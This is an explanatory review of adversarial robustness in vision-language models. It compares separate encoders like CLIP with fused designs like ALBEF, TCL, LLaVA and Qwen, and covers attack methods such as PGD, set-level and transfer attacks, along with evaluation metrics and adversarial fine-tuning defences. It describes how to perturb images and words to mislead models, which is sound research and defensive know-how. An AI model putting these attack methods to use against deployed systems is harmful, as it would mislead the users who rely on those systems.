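# Separate versus fused image and text encoders as a defence against adversarial inputs

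## How vision-language models combine images and text, and how robustness is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and relates them. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a photograph, and others write answers to questions about images such as charts or street scenes. Neural networks compute with numbers, so each model needs an encoder, which turns an image or a text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). These vectors are called the embedding of the input.

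An attacker can make a network that processes images output a wrong label, or even a sentence chosen in advance, by changing pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. The usual defence is to train the model on perturbed images, which is slow and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary ones. Some researchers have therefore looked for protection in the architecture, where there are plausible arguments for two opposite designs. Keeping image and text separate may make it possible to compare the two results and detect a conflict, while mixing them early may allow the text to help correct a corrupted image.

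### Where image and text meet

Most current models consist of transformer layers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each a vector representing a piece of a word or a small square patch of an image. Its central operation, attention, updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fusion boundary" for the first layer in which image and text tokens can interact. The main designs differ in where this boundary is.

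CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no such layer. The image passes through an image encoder and becomes one vector, the text passes through a text encoder and becomes another, and the model outputs the cosine similarity of the two, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. Awais, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision*, give the training objective for a batch of N image-text pairs:

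$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here v_i is the embedding of image i, t_j is the embedding of text j, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the similarity of the matching pair rises relative to the mismatched ones, and a second term makes the same comparison from text to image. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per label, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the label whose caption is most similar to the picture. An attacker therefore only needs to move the image embedding closer to a wrong caption than to the right one.

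ALBEF, a model that Salesforce researchers published in 2021, encodes image and text separately, then combines the two sequences of vectors in a joint encoder. A small output layer then estimates, for example, the probability that the image and text belong together. The separate encoders also train with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, so the model produces separate image and text embeddings as well as a fused one, and an attacker can target either kind.

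A third design joins the streams inside a large language model. In LLaVA, the image passes through a pretrained encoder (CLIP's, in the original version), a small projection layer converts the resulting vectors to the format of word tokens, and the language model reads them in sequence with the user's question. Flamingo, from DeepMind, keeps the image vectors outside the text sequence and lets the text tokens draw on them through extra layers of cross-attention. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, write the difference out. Suppose that a text has tokens x_1 to x_T and that an image with tokens y_1 to y_N stands after position K. With insertion, the last text token attends to everything in one operation:

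$$\mathrm{SA}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid x_{1\ldots K}\, y_{1\ldots N}\, x_{K+1\ldots T})$$

With cross-attention, it attends to the image in one operation and to the text in another, and the model typically adds the results:

$$\mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid y_{1\ldots N}) + \mathrm{MHA}(x_T \mid x_{1\ldots T})$$

MHA stands for multi-head attention, the standard form of the operation. With insertion, every layer of the language model updates the image vectors, whereas plain cross-attention leaves them as the encoder produced them. In both cases the image encoder runs without access to the question, so a perturbation that corrupts its output does so before the text has any effect.

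Image and text can be combined as early as the first layer of a shared transformer. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes ViLT as projecting raw image patches into vectors and processing them in the same layers as the text. Meta's Chameleon first passes the image through a discrete tokenizer, which replaces each region with an entry from a fixed codebook (vector quantisation). These codes then join the text in one sequence. The tokenizer processes the image alone, so even this design has a stage that text cannot influence.

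Fusion can also run in only one direction. In the models that Brown and colleagues trained, the image tokens come before the text, and each text token attends only to what precedes it. The text vectors can use information from the image from the first shared layer onwards, but the image vectors never receive information from the text. The text therefore cannot correct the image representation, although later layers may still weigh the two against each other.

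The literature has no settled names for these arrangements. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, class LLaVA as late fusion, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes it as early fusion. In a stricter usage, early fusion means that image and text form one sequence at or near the first layer of the whole model, and late fusion means that only final features or scores are combined. LLaVA fits neither description well because it is a fused model with a separate image encoder in front. A claim that "early fusion is robust" therefore needs checking against how images and text actually pass through the model.

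### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Separate encoders remain common in search. According to *EffiMiniVLM* (2026), independent encoding supports large-scale training and fast retrieval, since a service can store the image vectors in advance and compare each new query with them. Lac and Wu instead built a single encoder for searching document pages, in which raw image patches and text share every layer.

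Most vision-language models that write text use an image encoder followed by a language model. An and colleagues call encoder-based fusion the dominant paradigm for image comprehension, and Böhle and colleagues call token insertion the dominant way to connect the encoder to the language model. Böhle and colleagues also describe cross-attention models as scarce, although cross-attention trailed token insertion by only a few percent on most benchmarks when they trained both in the same way.

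A few developers have begun to drop the pretrained encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family that includes models with and without one. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a second encoder-free system, Inkling-Small from Thinking Machines Lab.

| Model | Processing of the image before it meets text | Source |
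|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Pretrained encoder, kept frozen | Brown and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | Encoder with 550 million parameters, frozen during pre-training | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K3 | Encoder trained from scratch together with the language model | Brown and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | One matrix multiplication (35 million parameters) on patches of 48 × 48 pixels | Google DeepMind |
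| Inkling-Small | Small four-layer network on patches of 40 × 40 pixels | Harwath and colleagues |

An encoder-free architecture lets image and text mix from the first layer, but the trained model may not use this ability. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong captions, and measured how much the internal image vectors changed. The vectors hardly changed up to layer 12 of 48. In Inkling-Small, they stayed almost constant up to layer 10 of 42 and changed only slightly with the caption after that. The team then ran text, image and audio through the early layers separately and merged them afterwards. Accuracy on 1,142 questions that require both picture and sound was the same as with joint processing, which suggests that the early layers had in effect become separate encoders. These tests used ordinary inputs, and perturbed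 ones might behave differently, but the result weakens any argument that early fusion protects a model simply because text is available from the start.

Removing the encoder also worsens performance when there is no attack. Brown and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same data with equal total compute, and the encoder-free versions did worse on visual questions at every size, especially those about charts and text within images. Enlarging the shared network by the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters did not close the gap. Giving the early shared layers parameters reserved for image tokens worked about as well as a separate encoder, so the loss seems to come from the lack of capacity dedicated to vision, not from combining images and text early.

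Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, are more optimistic about scale. They extrapolate that encoder-free models will match the loss of models with an encoder on multimodal data at about 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations of training, but will need considerably more to catch up on captioning and reading text in images. Brown and colleagues still found a deficit at up to 2.9 × 10²² operations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Brown and colleagues count all training, including text, while Chen and colleagues count only the language model's computation on multimodal data. For now, it is safer to assume that an encoder-free model will perform worse on clean images.

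Much less is public about the leading commercial systems. An and colleagues included only models with a verifiable architecture in their overview table, which lists no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer (a network that activates only some of its parts for each token) and calls it natively multimodal, which could describe several of the designs above. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Robustness results for open models therefore cannot be assumed to apply to closed ones.

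### The attacker

A robustness figure has no clear meaning without a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, distinguish poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data, from evasion attacks, which present a deceptive input to a finished model. Defences that rearrange the encoders mostly concern evasion. An untargeted evasion attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted one must produce a particular output, which is usually harder.

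The size of the permitted change is the perturbation radius, ε. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ bound, no single pixel value may change by more than ε:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 4/255 a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may alter all of them at once. This is why changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large shift in the embedding. The bound leaves out other kinds of attack. Printed patches and words written into the picture change a few regions drastically, and a model that withstands ε = 4/255 may still fail on them. Text has no pixel values, so attacks on the written input usually replace a limited number of words instead.

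The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the radius. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Gupta and Passerone place a grey-box attacker between them, who does not know the architecture but trains a substitute model and relies on perturbations that transfer from it to the target. They also report that Zhao and colleagues used pretrained CLIP models as substitutes and produced images that misled other large vision-language models at a high rate. Public encoders make such attacks easier because anyone can download the component that many models share.

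Three white-box tests are common in the literature. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in many small steps along the gradient, clipping it after each step to stay within ε of the original. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size automatically, which reduces the risk that a poorly chosen setting makes the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with another gradient-based attack and a black-box attack, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. AutoAttack was made for classifiers, so for a model that generates text, the evaluator must also decide what the attack should maximise and which answers count as wrong.

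The standard defence, adversarial training, builds such an attack into the training process. It is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L for an image x with correct answer y. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower that worst-case loss on average over the training data D. Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD, each of which adds a forward and backward pass to training. The resulting robustness is also specific to the kind of perturbation used in training.

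The formula for adversarial training doesn't depend on where a model combines image and text, so a developer can apply it to CLIP's image encoder alone or to an entire fused model. If a new design also contains an adversarially trained encoder, the training may account for the whole improvement in robustness, so the old design needs the same training for a fair comparison.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

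Papers report the outcome of an attack in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of models. An invented example has two models and 1,000 test images. The attack tries to change every correct answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 900 | 700 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Correct answers that the attack flips | 810 | 616 |
| Attack success rate | 810/900 = 90% | 616/700 = 88% |
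| Still correct under attack | 90 | 84 |
| Robust accuracy | 9% | 8.4% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate and looks slightly more robust. Yet it gives fewer correct answers under attack, and it gives far fewer without one. The attack success rate here counts only images that the model had right to begin with, so a model can improve its score by getting the vulnerable images wrong in advance. When the two measures use the same images and the attack is untargeted, a simple relation connects them:

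$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Some papers divide by all test images instead. If every wrong answer under attack counts as a success, the rates become 91% for A and 91.6% for B, and the order changes again. The drop in accuracy is even more misleading, at 81 percentage points for A and 61.6 for B, because accuracy cannot fall by more than its starting value. The relation above does not hold for targeted attacks, since an attack can fail to produce the intended answer and still make the model answer incorrectly.

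The remaining difference of six images in a thousand could also be due to chance. The full table gives no evidence that B's architecture offers any protection, although the success rates alone could give that impression. Both models are close to useless under this attack.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is measured against particular attacks. Worst-case accuracy may be lower, but not higher, because a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Researchers therefore expect a proposed defence to withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

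The most common reason for an inflated robustness result is gradient masking. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the model. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD stalls, and the reported accuracy stays high. Adversarial images still exist, though, because a slight change to a value near a rounding threshold makes the rounded value jump by 16. An adaptive attacker applies the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient, which is often enough to restore the attack. If the defence includes random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. A result is suspect if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or if accuracy stays well above zero however large ε becomes.

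Tests are especially likely to overstate the robustness of architectural defences. Adversarial training at least includes attacks on the model being defended, whereas a rearranged architecture may never have been attacked directly. Evaluators often reuse an attack written for the earlier design. If they compute perturbations on the original image encoder and test them on a model with a different encoder, they have run a transfer attack, and a good result may mean only that the two encoders differ. An attacker who obtains the new encoder can use its gradients to compute new perturbations.

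A module that compares the image with the text, or lowers the weight of whichever one disagrees, will catch many attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attack adds the module to its objective and searches for an image that both produces the wrong answer and passes the check. Discrete tokenizers need similar care in testing, because choosing the nearest codebook entry interrupts the gradient much as rounding does. Some of these defences may survive attacks designed against them, but only testing with such attacks can show this.

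Brown and colleagues point out that published vision-language models differ in data, training stages and compute as well as architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one choice. Their point is about accuracy on ordinary questions, but it applies equally to robustness. When a separate-encoder model withstands more attacks than a fused one, the cause may be its size or its training data.

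An evaluation of any proposed design therefore has to measure whether it raises accuracy under the strongest attack that uses full knowledge of the design, and how much it lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

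## CLIP against ALBEF and TCL: the same attack on separate and fused encoders

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) compares the same attacks on models with and without a fusion stage. The separate models were two versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) as its image encoder and one with a convolutional network (ResNet-101). The fused models were ALBEF and TCL, which has the same layers as ALBEF but different training objectives. In both fused models, a 12-layer ViT-B/16 encodes the image, six transformer layers encode the text, and six more combine the two. ALBEF and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP therefore share a type of image encoder, which makes them the closest pair for comparing the fused and separate designs.

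The main task was retrieval on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each. In text retrieval the model receives one of 1,000 test images and ranks the captions, and in image retrieval it receives a caption and ranks the images. The figures below count only the top-ranked result.

The attacks were white-box and untargeted. On images, the team ran ten steps of PGD with ε = 2/255, searching for the perturbation δ that moves the image embedding as far as possible from its original value:

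$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 2/255} \mathcal{L}\big(E_i(x_i+\delta),\, E_i(x_i)\big)$$

Here x_i is the image, E_i is the image encoder and 𝓛 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For text, BERT-Attack replaced one word with whichever candidate from a short list shifted the text embedding most. A transformer encoder outputs one vector per image patch and one summary vector, and an attacker can target either the summary vector or all the vectors. CLIP uses only the summary vector to compare images with text, so the figures that are comparable across models come from attacks on that vector.

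| Success rate, image-only attack | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 56.2% | 43.7% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 63.3% | 51.6% |

ALBEF did better than the matching CLIP in one retrieval direction and worse in the other. Zhang and colleagues concluded that whether pre-training was fused or separate made no significant difference to robustness. They saw a clearer gap between the two versions of CLIP and recommended the vision transformer over the convolutional network. When the attacker could also change one word, the attack succeeded about equally often against ALBEF and the matching CLIP in text retrieval (64.8% and 64.0%), but more often against ALBEF in image retrieval (62.4% and 51.1%).

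### The joint embedding as an extra target

With ALBEF and TCL, an attacker can instead move the output of the joint encoder E_m, where x_t is the text and E_t the text encoder:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 2/255} \mathcal{L}\big(E_m(E_i(x_i+\delta), E_t(x_t)),\; E_m(E_i(x_i), E_t(x_t))\big)$$

The gradient now runs back through the fusion layers, so the perturbation depends on the text as well as the image. This helped the attacker most in visual entailment, where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Perturbing both inputs through the separate embeddings succeeded in 39.5% of cases on ALBEF and 36.6% on TCL. Using the joint embedding raised these rates to 52.7% and 49.9%. The test included only pairs whose correct answer was "entailment", so the attacker had to break a match but never create a false one. In visual grounding, where the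 model locates the part of an image that a phrase describes, the gain on ALBEF was smaller, from 16.5% to 19.2% on the validation set.

Targeting the joint embedding gave no such gain in retrieval. On Flickr30K text retrieval, attacking both inputs succeeded in 66.4% of cases when the attack targeted ALBEF's separate embeddings and 65.7% when it targeted the joint one. ALBEF first compares the separate embeddings, as CLIP does, to make a shortlist, then uses the joint encoder to rank the shortlisted items. A corrupted image embedding can keep the right caption off the shortlist, so that the joint encoder never processes it. Even if the caption makes the shortlist, the joint encoder still receives the corrupted embedding. Entailment has no shortlist, and the answer depends only on the joint encoder's summary vector. A perturbation that moves the image embedding a long way may still have little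 effect on that vector, so targeting the vector directly works better.

These figures do not show that fusion makes a model weaker, because moving an embedding causes a wrong answer only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD on the loss of the entailment answer. This attack changed only the image and succeeded in 77.3% of cases on ALBEF and 72.5% on TCL, more than either embedding attack achieved by changing both image and text. CLIP's similarity score can be attacked end to end in the same way. An evaluator who attacks only the image encoder of a fused model will probably overestimate the model's robustness.

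A defender can also intervene in the fusion layers. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculated a second cross-attention map for function words such as "the" and subtracted it from the ordinary map. On retrieval, the average attack success rate fell by 18%, 13% and 53% on three models, while clean performance fell by only 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.6%. These figures don't show how accurate the models were under attack.

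### Accuracy that remained under attack

The 2022 paper gives only success rates and does not define success. Every text-retrieval rate on Flickr30K is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests that the team divided by all 1,000 images. If they had divided by only the initially correct images, most rates would not have been multiples of 0.1%.

Clean scores for the same models can be worked out from *Set-level Guidance Attack*, a later paper in which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the attacks at the same radius. Their text-retrieval rates fit fractions with a denominator of 959 for ALBEF, 949 for TCL, 815 for CLIP with the vision transformer and 783 for CLIP with the convolutional network. For example, 52.45% is 503 out of 959. This implies that they counted only images for which the model was initially correct, and that clean accuracy was 95.9%, 94.9%, 81.5% and 78.3% respectively. Lu and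 colleagues do not state these values, but the fit is close for all four models.

The clean scores also remove most of the remaining doubt about what the 2022 success rate measures. Zhang and colleagues report 18.5% success for the one-word attack on the convolutional CLIP, which gets about 21.7% of the images wrong without any attack. Their rate therefore cannot include all wrong answers and is most likely the drop in accuracy. Subtracting each model's drop from its clean accuracy leaves a robust accuracy of 47.2% for ALBEF, 25.3% for CLIP with the vision transformer and 15.0% for CLIP with the convolutional network. On this measure, ALBEF gave nearly twice as many correct answers under attack as the CLIP model with the same type of image encoder.

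With TCL included in the comparison, that no longer looks like a benefit of fusion. The next table gives the text-retrieval results of Lu and colleagues, converted into robust accuracy in the same way. All the attacks use ε = 2/255, and the last also changes a word.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD on the summary embedding | Set-level attack, image only | Set-level attack, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
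| ALBEF (fused) | 95.9% | 45.6% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| TCL (fused) | 94.9% | 21.0% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 81.5% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 10.6% | 5.9% | 0.6% |

Under plain PGD, TCL ended up slightly below CLIP. TCL has the same layers as ALBEF, so training alone produced a difference between them as large as the one between ALBEF and CLIP. The order of the two fused models also depends on which vectors the attack targets. When it moved all of the image vectors instead of the summary vector, it succeeded on 62.5% of ALBEF's initially correct images and 45.1% of TCL's.

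The differences in the table shrink sharply under the set-level attack. Plain PGD pushes the image embedding away from its old position regardless of where it lands. Each Flickr30K image has five correct captions, so an image that moves away from one caption may land near another. The set-level attack pushes the image away from all its captions at once and repeats the calculation at five image sizes, so that the perturbation does not depend on one scale. Although the attack uses only the separate image and text encoders, it left ALBEF and TCL with almost no correct answers, so their joint encoders did not repair the damage.

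ALBEF resisted attack better than CLIP on one dataset and worse on another. On Flickr30K text retrieval, Lu and colleagues found that plain PGD succeeded on 52.5% of initially correct images with ALBEF and 70.9% with the vision-transformer CLIP. On MSCOCO, a larger set of captioned photographs, their supplement reports 76.7% for ALBEF and 54.8% for CLIP. If either architecture offered protection, its advantage should hold on both datasets.

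ALBEF and TCL also take larger images than CLIP, 384 × 384 pixels rather than 224 × 224, so at the same radius an attacker can alter about three times as many values in the fused models. The fused models' higher clean scores may be partly due to fine-tuning on Flickr30K's training images, which is common for models of this kind. Neither paper separates these effects from the effect of fusion. The 2022 conclusion still holds in a weaker form. The experiments give no reason to expect protection from either design, but they could not have detected a modest benefit.

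### Transfer between fused and separate models

Even if each design is weak against a direct attack, a model might still resist perturbations computed on a model with a different architecture. *Set-level Guidance Attack* tested this between every pair of the four models, in both directions. The table shows the attack success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K, as a share of the images for which the target model initially retrieved a correct caption.

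| Attack computed on → tested on | Image only | One word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 21.2% | 12.6% | 45.4% |
| ALBEF → CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 10.9% | 27.2% | 33.4% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 → ALBEF | 3.9% | 8.1% | 13.4% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 → CLIP with ResNet-101 | 11.2% | 29.9% | 38.8% |

Image perturbations transferred poorly between the two designs, especially from CLIP to ALBEF. The higher success rates of combined attacks against CLIP come mainly from the changed word. A word chosen to mislead ALBEF misled CLIP in 27.2% of cases, close to the 31.8% for a word chosen to mislead CLIP. Some of these cases may not be real errors, because replacing a word in a short caption can change what it describes.

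*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) calls the gap between architectures a major obstacle for such attacks. The image-only column supports this, since twice as many perturbations transferred from ALBEF to TCL as to CLIP. With plain PGD, however, the transfer rate from ALBEF was only 3.1% to TCL, against 9.0% to CLIP, so a shared architecture is not enough to make a weak attack transfer.

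The asymmetry between CLIP and ALBEF is also hard to interpret. CLIP has lower clean accuracy, so more of its correct answers may be correct by only a small margin, which any disturbance could overturn. The team also had to resize every perturbed image to the target's input size, which alters the perturbation.

### Single-stream and dual-stream transformers

*Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) leaves out CLIP and compares two ways of combining inputs in a fused model. Single-stream models process image and text as one sequence in the same layers, while dual-stream models first process each input in its own transformer and then exchange information through cross-attention. The researchers attacked two models of each type on 5,000 questions about photographs. Their white-box method uses attention scores and gradients to find the image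 regions and words that most influence the answer, and concentrates the changes there. It ran for 40 steps and could replace up to three words.

The attack's highest reported success rate, 88.3%, was against the dual-stream model VLE, but the team used a radius of 14/255 in that test and at most 8/255 for the other models. The table compares all four at 8/255.

| Model | Type | Image only | Text only | Both |
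|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | Single-stream | 58.0% | 51.0% | 85.5% |
| VisualBERT | Single-stream | 53.4% | 37.7% | 76.5% |
| LXMERT | Dual-stream | 55.5% | 59.5% | 84.1% |
| VLE | Dual-stream | 52.8% | 66.5% | 80.5% |

The image-only rates lie within about five points of one another, and the combined rates of the two types overlap. Guan and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the types. Dual-stream models were more vulnerable to changes in the text, which the team took as a sign that these models rely more on text. The rates are not precise enough to support a finer ranking, because a second table in the paper gives 80.2% instead of 84.1% for the combined attack on LXMERT.

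The image encoders also differ. ViLT projects image patches directly into the shared layers and VLE has a CLIP-type encoder, while VisualBERT and LXMERT take region features from an object detector. The detector could explain VisualBERT's lower combined rate, but LXMERT also has one and did no better than ViLT.

A strengthened version of the attack succeeded more often on the dual-stream models (94.5% on LXMERT and 95.5% on VLE) than on the single-stream ones (89.0% on ViLT and 70.2% on VisualBERT). This may not mean that dual-stream models are weaker, because the strengthened version did worse than the original on VisualBERT and so was evidently not equally suited to every model. On a second task, judging statements about where objects are, it raised the success rate from 59.3% to 91.9% on ViLT and from 54.0% to 91.2% on LXMERT, so the original attack was clearly far from the worst case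 for either type.

### Deeper fusion in newer models

The models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards and mostly choose from fixed answers or rank candidates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models that generate text in *FusionAudit* and grouped them by how far visual information enters the language model. Models in the first group connect an image encoder to a language model through a projection. Those in the second had large-scale joint training on images and text, but image features still enter only once. Those in the third either feed image features into several layers or share layers between image and text from the start. The test used 1,500 questions about charts, documents and pictures, and 40 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255.

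The deeper groups withstood more attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a pixel attack that concentrates on the first word at which the correct and incorrect answers diverge. On average, it succeeded on 88.8% of initially correct answers in the first group, 73.7% in the second and 56.8% in the third. But the groups differ in much more than fusion. For example, average clean accuracy was 34.5% in the first and 77.7% in the third. The researchers describe the trend as correlational.

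The Qwen models allow a closer comparison because they come from one developer. The success rates below are for whichever of the paper's two attacks on the final answer succeeded more often, and robust accuracy is calculated from them.

| Model | Fusion | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Shallow | 77.3% | 66.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Deep | 80.7% | 61.1% | 31.4% |
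| Qwen3.5-4B | Deep | 79.5% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Shallow | 80.1% | 59.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Deep | 82.5% | 56.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Deep | 82.7% | 39.2% | 50.3% |

At both sizes, moving from shallow to deep fusion added only three to six points of robust accuracy. The later step, between two generations that the study classes as deep fusion, added 13 to 15 points. Better training data or methods could explain either increase. The deep group contains two different designs, so a change in architecture may also have contributed to the later increase.

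The audit gives firmer support to the earlier finding about the joint embedding. In the deep group, an attack on the image encoder's output succeeded in only 16.5% of cases, less than a third of the rate for the attack on the answer. To find the stage at which an attack takes effect, the team also replaced the internal vectors of the language model's early layers with those from the clean image. This restored the right answer in 92.2% of the cases examined in the first group and 25.6% in the third. In deeply fused models, the altered image evidently still affects the answer through later layers, and a test of the encoder alone misses much of this effect.

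*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) makes nearly the opposite claim about fusion and robustness, that targeted attacks are more feasible against BLIP-2, where visual features enter early and deeply, than against LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. This comparison cannot settle the matter either, because the published models differ in training as well as in structure. Its classification of the models is also contestable, since *FusionAudit* places BLIP-2 and LLaVA in the same group.

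No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a separate-encoder model and a fused model on the same images and text, at the same size, and then attacked both with methods suited to each. The closest controlled experiment, *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), does not involve language. It compares early and late fusion of two images made from the same financial data, one showing prices and trading volume and the other technical indicators. Late fusion generally lost less accuracy when the attacker could change only one image, although one late-fusion network failed completely when only the indicator image was altered. Attacks on both images remained difficult to withstand. Late fusion can help here because the intact image carries much of the same information as the altered one, whereas a question such as "What colour is the car?" does not supply the information lost from a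 corrupted photograph.

Researchers do compare early and late fusion of images and text for other purposes. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) finds that early fusion gives lower loss on text and late fusion gives lower loss on images. Early fusion comes out ahead in practice because late fusion's advantage on images fades as models grow. The paper covers only training loss and ordinary tasks, but attacking models trained in this kind of experiment would test fusion far better than comparing CLIP with ALBEF.

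## Hardening CLIP's image and text encoders one at a time

The models compared so far were not trained to resist attacks, and neither design protected them. A stronger security argument for separate encoders is that a developer can repair one at a time. CLIP's encoders interact only when their outputs are compared, so a developer can retrain one on attacked inputs and put it back. This isn't possible with a model that mixes image and text from the first layer, because it has no separate encoder to replace. Systems that use CLIP should keep working as long as the new encoder's outputs stay close to the old ones.

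Developers can also replace the image encoder in ALBEF and LLaVA with a hardened one, but this leaves the shared layers after it unchanged. CLIP's two encoders make up nearly the whole model, so hardening both could in principle protect all of it.

### Retraining the image encoder

Mao and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder φ on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while the text encoder ψ stays fixed. With t_k as the caption for class k, and z as the perturbed version of an image x of class y, the adversarial training uses the loss

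$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y)))}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)))}$$

This loss depends only on how the image compares with 1,000 fixed captions. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that training can therefore distort how images relate to any other text. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so an embedding can grow or shrink without affecting the loss. LLaVA and similar models use the embedding with its length intact, so these changes can disrupt them.

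The team's own method, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It keeps an unaltered copy of the encoder, φ_Org, as a reference, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

For each training image, the reference copy computes the embedding of the clean picture. Ten steps of PGD then search for the altered picture whose embedding, in the encoder being trained, is farthest from the clean one. Training updates the encoder's weights to bring the two embeddings closer together. This needed only two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

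The same loss protects performance on ordinary images, because the unaltered picture is itself one of the candidates for z. If even the worst candidate ends up near the reference point, the clean picture does too. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small shift in the embedding cannot change its similarity to any text t by much:

$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))| \le \min\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \tfrac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

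The inequality holds for any two vectors, including when the first comes from a perturbed image. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. That is still a large change for CLIP, given that Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured an average similarity of only 0.285 between 10,000 ImageNet photographs and their correct labels. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low loss does not guarantee that every perturbed image's embedding stays this close to the original.

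### The cost in clean accuracy

*Robust CLIP* reports white-box tests with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. All models use CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. The last three columns show averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, ε = 2/255 | Other datasets, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
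| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
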